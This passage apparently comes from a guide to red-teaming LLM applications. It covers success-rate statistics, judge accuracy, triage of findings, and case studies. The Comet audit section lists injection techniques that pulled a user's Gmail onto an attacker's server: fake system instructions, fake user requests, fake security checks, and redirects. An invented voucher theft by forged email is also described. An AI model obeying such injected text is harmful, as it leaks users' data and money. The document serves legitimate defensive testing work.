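The formula applies to both the tester and the attacker. A tester who makes ten attempts will usually miss an attack that works once in a hundred. But a criminal who can send 1,000 emails to the invented retailer should expect about ten refunds from the same attack, worth up to 1,000 euros.

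The same calculation can give an upper limit on p from a series of failures. Suppose 300 attempts have all failed. If p were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, and if p were higher, it would happen even less often. So 1% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on p. For n attempts that all fail, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

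A small number of attempts gives a very weak upper bound on an attack's success rate. After ten attempts that all fail, the bound is 26%. After five, which is garak's default, it is 45%, so the attack could still succeed almost half the time.

The bound applies only to the attack the testers repeated, in the version and setting where they repeated it. If one email fails three hundred times, the testers have strong evidence about that email but very little about a different one.

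### What repeated attacks achieved in practice

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI measured how repeating attacks affected their success against an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent does office tasks while reading data that contains hostile instructions. The five attacker goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once.

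Developers and security firms have published similar measurements for newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces a comparison that includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows the formula's result for each one-attempt rate.

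| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, office tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

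Repeated attempts helped the attacker in every row, but less than the formula predicts from the average, probably because the average mixes easy and hard cases. If five of ten attack cases never work and the other five work 10% of the time, the average is 5%, and the formula predicts a 99% success rate after 100 attempts. The real figure would be 50%, because the first five would still fail every time. An auditor should therefore apply the formula to each case separately.

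An overall success rate also hides differences in harm. CAISI found that attacks often hijacked the agent into downloading and running a malicious script, while attacks to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do great damage. A report on the invented retailer should give separate rates for refunds and leaked addresses, since an average would not show how often either attack succeeded.

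Even when few attempts succeed, a large number of them can expose every kind of violation being tested. In the contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Only about 3.4% succeeded, yet every model eventually committed every kind of violation the organisers had targeted. On a selected set of the attacks, success approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

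### Why a clean run does not bound a new attacker

The zero-success bound assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, but a real attacker looks for one that the testers missed. When CAISI and UK AISI tested a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them against the same agent on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. Testing only existing attacks would therefore have underestimated the danger. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

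A more recent test covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in auto mode, where software instead of the user decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

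The 720 attempts covered only 72 different scenarios, and all of them failed, which gives an upper bound of about 4% on the share of similar scenarios that would succeed within ten attempts. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would wrongly lower the bound to 0.4%. Even the 4% bound does not cover attacks tuned to the models tested, because Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of them. In late August, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a tailored attack on the same product. It succeeded in ten of 15 runs across three variants, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that this attack's success rate was not near zero.

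Running more attempts does not solve the problem. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed injection attempts offered no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The formula would give a bound of 0.05% for those attempts, but that bound does not apply to an attack that nobody tried.

Attacks with different wordings may be nearly the same attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods new to them. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in at most 11. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same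 pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

The researchers suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks. Both tools rewarded variety, but they measured it by wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An auditor should group attack cases by technique and entry point and report how many groups the test covered, because minor edits can easily inflate the number of texts.

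### The invented run of 4,000 attempts

The auditor of the invented support assistant plans 400 attack cases with ten attempts each, for a total of 4,000 attempts. The auditor assigns the most cases to email, in line with the threat model.

| Entrance | Fixed | Mutated | Adaptive | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Customer email | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Delivery note | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
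| Help page | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All entrances | 150 | 150 | 100 | 400 |

For the adaptive cases, an attacker model first searches for a promising text. The testers then freeze that text and run it ten times. They log the search separately, because counting its failed drafts as attempts would make the final attack look weaker than it is. Freezing the text also lets them replay exactly the same attack at the retest.

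If an attempt takes 20 seconds and the tool runs five at once, the 4,000 attempts take about four and a half hours. A 1% bound on every case would require 300 attempts per case, or 120,000 in all, which would take more than five days of continuous running and 30 times as many model calls. Most of those calls would go to attacks that never come close to working. It makes more sense to run ten attempts per case and then repeat selected cases, especially those where the logs contain a refund request from the model that only the code blocked.

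Ten attempts will still miss some working attacks, because a case that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. If 20 of the 400 cases were like that, the run would reveal eight of them on average. However, if several of the 20 exploit the same weakness, one success may lead the testers to it. This is a good reason to use many varied cases with moderate repetition.

If all 4,000 attempts failed, the auditor should calculate the upper bound by dividing 3 by the 400 cases, not by the 4,000 attempts, which would give 0.08%. The correct result is 0.75% for the share of similar cases that would succeed within ten attempts. For the 160 email cases alone, it is about 1.9%. These bounds are strictly valid only if the testers drew their cases at random from the attacks that real criminals will use, which nobody can do. The report should state the number of cases, techniques and attempts,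 and give a bound only with this condition attached.

### Faults that can spoil the run

Testers can send all 4,000 attempts through the chat window with little extra work, since most tools can connect to it. The email path needs a custom connector that sends a message and waits for the application to process it. However, testing only the chat window can miss attacks that would succeed through email. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts of an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment, but in a graphical interface the success rate after 200 attempts reached 57.1%, even with safeguards switched on.

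A rate limit can make an application seem safer than the tests have shown. Suppose the invented application starts rejecting the tool's requests after 1,500 attempts. A judge that looks for refunds finds none in the remaining 2,500, so the summary lists them as failed attacks even though they never reached the model. The testers can catch this by sending an ordinary customer question after every 50 attacks and stopping if the assistant doesn't answer. They should also run the cases in random order, so that an interruption doesn't remove all the evidence about one entry point.

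The testers can prevent some of these blocks by sending fewer requests at once. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, runs five tests in parallel by default to stay within most model providers' limits. If the retailer's own limit causes the block, the retailer can lift it for the test accounts, and the testers can examine the limit separately. The limit is a real defence, but an attacker may get around it by waiting or using many accounts.

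The model may also change during the run, and attack success rates can differ greatly between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan figures ranging from 2.3% successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An update to one model will usually matter less than that, but it can still make a combined rate for attempts before and after the update meaningless. Where the provider allows it, the retailer fixes the exact model version for the test copy. The testers log the version returned with each response and run the same 20 cases at the beginning and the end. If the version changes after attempt 2,600, they can repeat the whole run overnight, which is better than reporting one rate for two different applications.

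## Checking the automated results by hand

The automated run gives the auditor a log of every attempt and a list of candidates, the attempts that the judge flagged as successful. People then have to confirm or reject the candidates and check some of the unflagged attempts, because judges also miss some real successes. In the invented engagement, this checking takes three of the 20 person-days.

### Three kinds of judge and how they go wrong

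The simplest judges match strings without accounting for what the words mean in context. Many look for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and count the attack as successful if they find none. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it recorded a failed attack when the model announced that it was willing to produce unethical content.

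A classifier is a model trained to label text, for instance as safe or unsafe. It can label a harmless reply unsafe because the subject is dangerous. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation classifier wrongly flagged 34 replies from one model. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or weapons. The classifier also has no category for misinformation, which explains most of the successful attacks it missed.

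A language-model judge receives written instructions and the exchange, and returns a verdict. It can consider context, but it may misinterpret its instructions or be misled by the tone of a reply. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*, added one refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. Three small open models then reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts.

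Applications add another source of error, because a model can make up the secret that the attacker wants. If the hypothetical support assistant gives a plausible address for an order that doesn't exist, a judge given only the reply can't distinguish this from a real leak. The assistant may also report a refund without calling the refund function.

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies to jailbreak attempts. A human annotator had labeled 48 of the replies as successful jailbreaks, a rate about as low as audits often find. The table gives the results for four of the judges.

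| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 22% |

The judge closest to the annotator was OpenAI's GPT-4o when given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. With a different prompt, the same model scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The study had only one annotator, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion about what counts as harm.

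The choice of judge can change which model looks more vulnerable. One of the two tested models looked worse under the HarmBench classifier and the other looked worse under OpenAI's classifier, although the human labels showed little difference. An auditor who changes the judge between the first test and the retest could therefore report an improvement that never happened. The log should record the judge's model version, instructions and cutoff.

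### Measured accuracy

Brokman and colleagues compared four free scanners, including garak and PyRIT, in late 2024. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that the scanners' judges made errors of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's language-model judge was the most reliable. All four tools have changed since then, so the figures describe old versions.

Among more recent studies, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked judges of harmful replies. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) and *SynChain* (2026) checked judges of attacks on applications and agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection against agents that run commands on a computer, and compared a single judge with a panel of three models from different companies.

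| Study | Human-checked sample | Judge's result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 replies | Right on 234; missed 26 violations and raised ten false alarms |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 jailbreak attempts | Missed 24% of successes; flagged 2% of failures |
| Yin and colleagues | 200 injection attempts | Right on 196 |
| *SynChain* | 100 agent logs | Right on 96; four false alarms and no misses |
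| Nguyen and colleagues, one judge | 219 agent runs | Missed 40% of successes; 29% of flags were wrong |
| Nguyen and colleagues, panel of three | The same runs | Missed 5% of successes; 7% of flags were wrong |

Much of the variation probably depends on how obvious a success is. In Yin and colleagues' test, a hijacked model often returned a fake error message instead of an answer, and the two human annotators agreed on every case. Successes in specialist subjects are harder to recognize. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 11% of successes in cybersecurity but 33% in biology.

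*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. Human reviewers checked 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful and confirmed only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. These replies were harder to judge than those in an ordinary log because one judge had already flagged them all, but an auditor reading a list of flagged attempts is working with the same kind of selection.

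A judge's published accuracy may not carry over to a new application. Gao found that the HarmBench classifier caught 97% of successes on its own validation set, but it caught only 27 of 48 in Wan and colleagues' test. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues' panel of judges worked well, but Schwinn and colleagues found that the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on some kinds of request. The auditor has to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the application under test.

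### Making success a recorded fact

Where possible, the auditor should rely on tool logs and planted markers, such as the canaries in UK AISI's test, instead of a judge's opinion. Jannawar (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, planted markers in ten restricted documents of a test application and reports that four of them surfaced in replies. The thesis describes some of its results as expected, so this rate is weak evidence. But a marker in a reply to an unauthorised user proves, without any interpretation, that restricted text reached that user.

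The invented retailer's test copy contains made-up customers, so their addresses can serve as markers if each one is unique. The testers also put a random string into the system prompt. Software can then search all 4,000 logs for the addresses and the string in seconds.

Some goals still require a judgement about language, but the question can be narrow. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests, defines success through yes-or-no checks on tool calls and sent emails. If an outcome is free text, software extracts the relevant field, such as the body of one email. A language model then answers one question about that field three times, and the majority answer determines the result.

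Recorded facts can mislead too. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that AgentDojo, the simulated office mentioned earlier, counts an attack as failed if the agent misspells the attacker's email address. The agent still obeyed the attacker, and a small correction might make the attack work. Nguyen and colleagues compared their single judge with checks on files and other traces, and the two disagreed on about 11% of runs. In roughly three quarters of these disagreements, only the judge counted the attack as successful. A sample of these cases suggested that the agent had often started to follow the attacker's instructions but hadn't finished. In the other disagreements, the agent's normal work had often happened to look like the attack.

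For the invented assistant, an automated check can miss a payment that the refund system books after the tool has looked, or an address that the model spells backwards. The testers can catch late payments by searching the payment record again at the end of the run. They also keep a separate list of attempts in which the model requested a forbidden refund and the code blocked it, because only the code prevented those refunds.

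### What 268 flags are worth

Suppose 80 of the 4,000 invented attempts truly succeed. The judge, which combines record checks with a language model that reads the replies, catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures as successes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Attack failed | 196 | 3,724 | 3,920 |
| Total | 268 | 3,732 | 4,000 |

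Only 72 of the 268 flags (27%) are real, although the judge is right about 95% of all attempts. Failed attempts outnumber successful ones by 49 to one, so even a small error rate on failed attempts produces more false positives than there are successful attempts.

The apparent success rate is 268 out of 4,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Let a be the apparent rate, r the true rate, s the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Flags come from both groups:

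a = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives:

r = (a − f) / (s − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

With these values of s and f, the judge's apparent rate is too high whenever the true rate is below one third. Gao uses a simpler correction, multiplying the apparent rate by the share of flags that are real. This removes the false alarms but does not add back the eight misses, so here it gives 1.8%.

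The auditor has to estimate s and f from examples that people have labelled, which adds a great deal of uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 6%. With 2,000 labelled failures, the interval narrows to between 0.6% and 3.5%, but people then have to read half as many attempts as the run contains. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If s is barely larger than f, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

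For an audit of this size, it is better to read all 268 flagged attempts. That gives an exact count of 72 confirmed successes and leaves only the misses to estimate. Dividing 72 by 0.90, the share of successes that get flagged, gives an estimated total of 80. The full correction is more useful when a run produces more flags than people can read.

Counting attack cases instead of attempts can make the exaggeration worse. The 80 successes come from 12 of the 400 cases. The other 388 cases fail on all ten attempts. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 5% and its errors are independent, each of these cases has a 40% chance of at least one flag, and about 156 of them will appear to have worked. Real errors tend to cluster, because a judge that misclassifies one reply will often misclassify a similar one, but a single flag is still poor evidence that a case works. Schwinn and colleagues found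 this problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply the judge rates most harmful.

### Looking for the eight misses

An auditor might read a random sample of 200 unflagged attempts to see what the judge missed. With eight misses among 3,732 unflagged attempts, the sample would contain 0.43 misses on average and have a 64% chance of containing none. Finding none would be weak evidence, since that result would also be compatible with about 55 misses in the whole set.

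Most of the reading should go where misses are more likely. The auditor can start with the 12 confirmed cases, because an attack that worked once has probably worked again. These cases include 120 attempts, and the judge flagged 72 of them correctly and about two wrongly. Reading the 46 it did not flag would reveal all eight misses.

This would not help if the judge missed every success of a particular kind, because none of those cases would be on the confirmed list. The auditor should therefore also read one attempt from every case that nobody has opened yet, about 232 cases if the false alarms are spread evenly. Together with the flagged attempts, that makes 546 exchanges, which take about 18 of the 24 available working hours at two minutes each.

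A second judge of a different type can help reviewers choose which attempt to read from each case. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 replies, but those included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Attempts on which two judges disagree are therefore good ones to read, though both judges may miss the same attack.

### The Singapore pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how testing firms deal with these problems on real products. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or intended for release, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not only its model. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report*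 (2025) says that most testers used a few hundred test cases and that many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

Most testers used both language-model judges and human reviewers. The report concludes that human review alone cannot cover enough cases, but that judges need careful instructions, extensive calibration against human verdicts and continued monitoring for silent failures. In a contribution to the report, the consultancy PwC recommends that experts test a smaller sample to check whether the judge works as intended. It also warns that the judge may be biased if it and the application use models from the same family, though PwC had not seen this in its own work. Nguyen and colleagues later measured a small effect of this kind. Compared with their other two judges, their OpenAI judge was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards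 others.

Another contributor, from the testing company Ragas, advises reviewers to write down a reason for each verdict. In the invented audit, the testers could turn a reason such as "no such customer exists" into an automatic check. A verdict of "fail" with no reason would not help them improve the judge.

The pilot also encouraged testers to look inside applications. One application, at Changi General Hospital, summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. Its tester, SoftServe, first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then added checks on the facts the model had extracted and on whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the standard medical guideline. Ordinary scripts could perform both checks, which reduced reliance on a judge and made errors easier to trace.

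The pilot provides limited evidence for security audits. Only three of the 17 projects tested security, while 15 tested accuracy or robustness. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the report describes what testers did and found difficult, but it can't show how accurate their judges were. Singapore has continued the work through a successor programme, which began in July 2025 according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

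### When reviewers disagree or get tired

Researchers measure automated judges against human verdicts, but people also disagree with each other. Their agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nguyen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.85 on whether an agent had followed an injected instruction. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached 0.69 on whether replies were harmful. It may be easier to agree on what an agent did than on whether a reply is harmful, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

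Reviewers can also be misled by the same replies as judges. Two of Gao's annotators labelled 80 harmful replies that had fooled a judge and disagreed on five. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one annotator. A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what they know. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

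Purpura and colleagues name fatigue as another cause of inconsistent verdicts, though they don't measure it. Fatigue is likely with the invented log, because nearly three out of four flags are false and a reviewer can easily start rejecting them all. The auditor can test for this by adding 20 attempts with known outcomes to the queue. A second reviewer should also label about 50 attempts without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. When the two disagree, they should write a rule for similar cases, such as one on whether a street name without a house number counts as a leaked address, and apply it to earlier verdicts.

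### From 80 successes to three weaknesses

The auditor must still triage confirmed successes by reproducing each one, removing duplicates, finding the cause and deciding whether it matters in this application. The German security firm SRLabs recommends similar checks for weaknesses that AI tools report in source code. Its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* sets the minimum evidence as a short reproduction, a failing test or an argument that an outsider can reach the dangerous action. The firm also advises limiting the number of reports, since teams learn to ignore a tool that produces too many.

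To reproduce a success, the testers reset the copy and send the saved text again. A failed replay doesn't prove that the first result was false. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten replays in a row. If the payment record shows a forbidden refund, the testers still count the attack as a success and report how often it recurred.

The testers then group the successes by cause. Two emails with completely different wording may exploit the same missing check, while two similar chat messages may exploit different ones. A practical test is whether one fix would stop both. To find the cause, the testers follow the log from the attacker's text to the tool call, then call the tool directly without the model. In the invented audit, this leaves three weaknesses:

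| Weakness | Attack cases | Successes | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in emails and delivery notes triggers refunds | 7 | 50 | The refund function does not check whether the customer asked for the refund |
| A customer can obtain another customer's address | 3 | 22 | The order lookup accepts any order number that the model supplies |
| The assistant reveals its instructions and tool descriptions | 2 | 8 | The model has this text in its context and sometimes repeats it |

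The number of successes depends on how many cases the auditor wrote for each path, so it is a poor measure of how serious a weakness is. The address leak has fewer than half as many successes as the refund attack, but it could expose every customer whose order number an attacker can guess. The auditor reads the disclosed instructions before rating the third weakness, which matters little if they contain only general guidance. If they also list the conditions under which the assistant grants refunds without questions, an attacker can use them to write a more convincing email.

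## Expert testing and what it adds to automation

The experts in the invented audit have six days. They start with three confirmed weaknesses and the logs of 4,000 attempts. More of the same attacks would add little, so they look for paths that the auditor didn't know about when writing the attack cases, and for harm that no automated check would have recognised.

### Reading the code and following the text

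The experts begin with the design documents, the system prompt and the code, and note every check that one part of the application relies on another to perform. Inconsistencies are a good lead, and Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, gives the example of an access check that is missing at one entry point but present at similar ones. His team uses AI agents for much of this reading, as he explains in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). The agents first list the components, the entry points and the purpose of each, because a library may be meant to run commands. This behavior is an exploitable flaw only if it is unintended and untrusted data can reach it. A researcher validates every result before GitHub reports it.

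Experts trace untrusted text forward from each entry point, as in the threat model. They also work backward from each function that could do damage and list everything that can call it. In the invented audit, the backward search shows that the refund function can pay by voucher as well as to the customer's card, and that the assistant puts the voucher code in its reply. The threat model doesn't include this.

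### Combining small weaknesses

A voucher code in a reply is harmless if the reply goes to the right customer. But the email intake identifies customers by the sender's address, which anyone can forge, and ignores the standard checks for forged senders. It also replies to whatever address the message specifies. Each of these weaknesses might receive a low rating on its own.

Together they allow a theft. One expert, posing as a made-up customer, politely asks for a refund of the last order as a voucher and gives a different reply address. The assistant issues the voucher and emails the code to the expert. The expert's message contains no hidden text, and a real customer might have written all of it.

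The 160 automated email cases missed this because the connector sent all of them from the testers' own address. Even with a forged sender, the judge would probably have accepted the refund as one the customer had requested. The fix for the refund weakness from the automated run would not help either, because the forged email would pass the refund function's new check that the customer asked for the refund.

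### Testing the business rules

During scoping, the retailer explained that the 100-euro refund limit applies to a whole order and that an employee must approve anything above it. An expert then requested three 100-euro refunds for different items in a 300-euro order, and the assistant paid all three. Earlier fuzzing had sent thousands of calls to the refund function without detecting the problem because it checked only that refunds did not exceed the order's price. Software could easily have checked the per-order limit if someone had first specified it.

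Practitioners surveyed by the tool vendor Pentest-Tools named business logic as the biggest limitation of AI testing tools, ahead of creativity and chaining attacks. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* gives some of their examples, such as a coupon that should work only once per customer and a shopping cart that gives goods away when someone enters a negative quantity.

### Turning an idea into automated cases

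A successful manual attack does not show how often the attack works or which details matter. The expert therefore turns the forged email into a template, and software varies the customer, the language, the reason for the refund and the reply address. Running thirty variants ten times each takes about 20 minutes at the speed of the main run. The judge also needs a new rule that counts an attempt as successful if a voucher code reaches an address that does not belong to the customer. The testers can reuse the cases and the rule at the retest.

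An expert can also get ideas from attempts in which only the code stopped a refund, and can look for another route to the same function. An automated attacker whose only feedback is "no refund" might drop that line of attack.

### The audit of the Comet browser

Perplexity, an AI company, hired outside experts to attack its web browser, Comet, before the launch. An assistant in Comet's sidebar can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes the April 2025 tests.

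The testers divided the product into two trust zones, areas within which data and commands deserve the same degree of trust. One was the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The testers then examined the tools that carry data between the two, such as those that fetch pages and control the browser. Because cookies keep the user logged in, the assistant can access the user's mailbox if it opens their webmail.

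Every exploit began with a user asking for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and ended with the user's Gmail messages on the attacker's server. The testers used four techniques, often in combination:

- **Summarisation instructions:** the page claimed that the assistant had to collect its content in a particular way before summarising it.
- **Fake security mechanisms:** the page presented the theft as a test for bots or a safety check.
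- **Fake system instructions:** text on the page imitated the format of a message from the assistant's operator.
- **Fake user requests:** text on the page imitated a message from the user. In one two-stage attack, it gave the assistant permission to share personal data, and a second page then made use of that permission.

Several exploits also relied on an ordinary web redirect. The assistant opened an address on the attacker's site, which forwarded it to Gmail, and then treated the user's emails as part of the page it was processing. A tester who knew only about prompts might not have thought of this.

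The testers accidentally misspelled words in one fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the exploit needed the mistakes, but does not say how many times the test was repeated, so chance may have played a part. Either way, testers should save the exact text of a working attack, including any mistakes, and should not give up on an idea because one polished version failed.

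Trail of Bits recommends limiting the assistant's permissions and separating system instructions, user input and outside content. It also advises developers to build a library of injection techniques and run it regularly, which turns the experts' ideas into automated tests. The audit is good evidence that experts can find a route from a web page to a mailbox. It doesn't show that an automated attacker would have missed the route, because nobody ran one on the same version.

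### Crucible and the case for scripts

Dreadnode, which sells tools for automated attacks on AI systems, runs a free practice site called Crucible. Its LLM challenges are small applications that users attack through a chat page or with their own programs, usually to extract a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The researchers work for Dreadnode, so they have an interest in the result.

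Their main measure is the share of user-challenge pairs that ended in a solution. If one user tries four challenges, that makes four pairs.

| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Partly automated, partly by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two groups above) | 347 | 69.5% |
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

The headline comparison is 69.5% against 47.6%, but more than half of the "automated" pairs also involved work by hand. Users may have turned to scripts after failing by hand, which would put more of the difficult problems in the mixed group. The lower rate for mixed approaches therefore doesn't show that human effort got in the way.

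Users also chose their own method, and those who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average user and may be more determined. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although only a handful of users automated anything on some of these. Mulla and colleagues warn that users have more reason to automate hard challenges than easy ones, which may exaggerate the advantage of automation on the hardest.

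Persistence may account for much of the difference. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. The researchers inferred the method from the logs, and their first rule labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who soon lost interest would count as a manual failure. In one automated session, a user failed 613 times to read a hidden database table, then succeeded on the 614th attempt, which misspelled the table's name. In a manual session, a user got a secret on the 12th attempt by asking for it as the answer to a riddle.

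The paper is a poor source on speed because its figures conflict. It gives median solving times of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, a ratio of nearly eight, but states the ratio as 5.2. For a challenge called popcorn, the text reports a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table lists no manual solution.

### People against automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a better result for human experts. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work and adapted them to it. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the 12.

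One method was an adaptive search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attacks. Another was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both worked far better than a fixed attack. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the standard attack text from the AgentDojo test environment never worked, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

The search and the contest overlapped in 29 scenarios, each of which combined a model, a defence and an attacker's goal.

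| Attacker | Scenarios in which an attack worked |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best participant among those who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, with up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The top figure is hard to compare with the search's result, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search had one run. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved its result considerably. The best participant beat the search by only about two scenarios, and participants did not put equal effort into every scenario. An audit with one or two experts is more like a single participant than the crowd, so the contest is weak evidence that a hired expert will beat a good automated attacker. It is stronger evidence for using several people with different habits.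 The automated search tried many encodings, languages and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

These results are compatible with those from Crucible because the search attack ran without human guidance, whereas people on Crucible chose which attacks to automate and could change scripts that failed. The Crucible study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who did not. Together, the two studies support giving skilled people automated tools, but they don't show how much of an audit can run without those people.

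### AI agents against professional testers

An AI agent can do more of an expert's job than an attack script can, because it chooses its own targets and tools. The trials described here concern ordinary networks and software, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. They still matter for LLM applications because much of such an application is ordinary code.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module that checks findings before submission. They compared about ten hours of each participant's work and scored findings by severity and technical difficulty.

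| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | About $60, from average US pay |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | About $60 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, ahead of nine professionals, and cost about as much per hour as a person. The low price advertised in the paper, $18 an hour, is for the GPT-5 version, which beat only five of the professionals.

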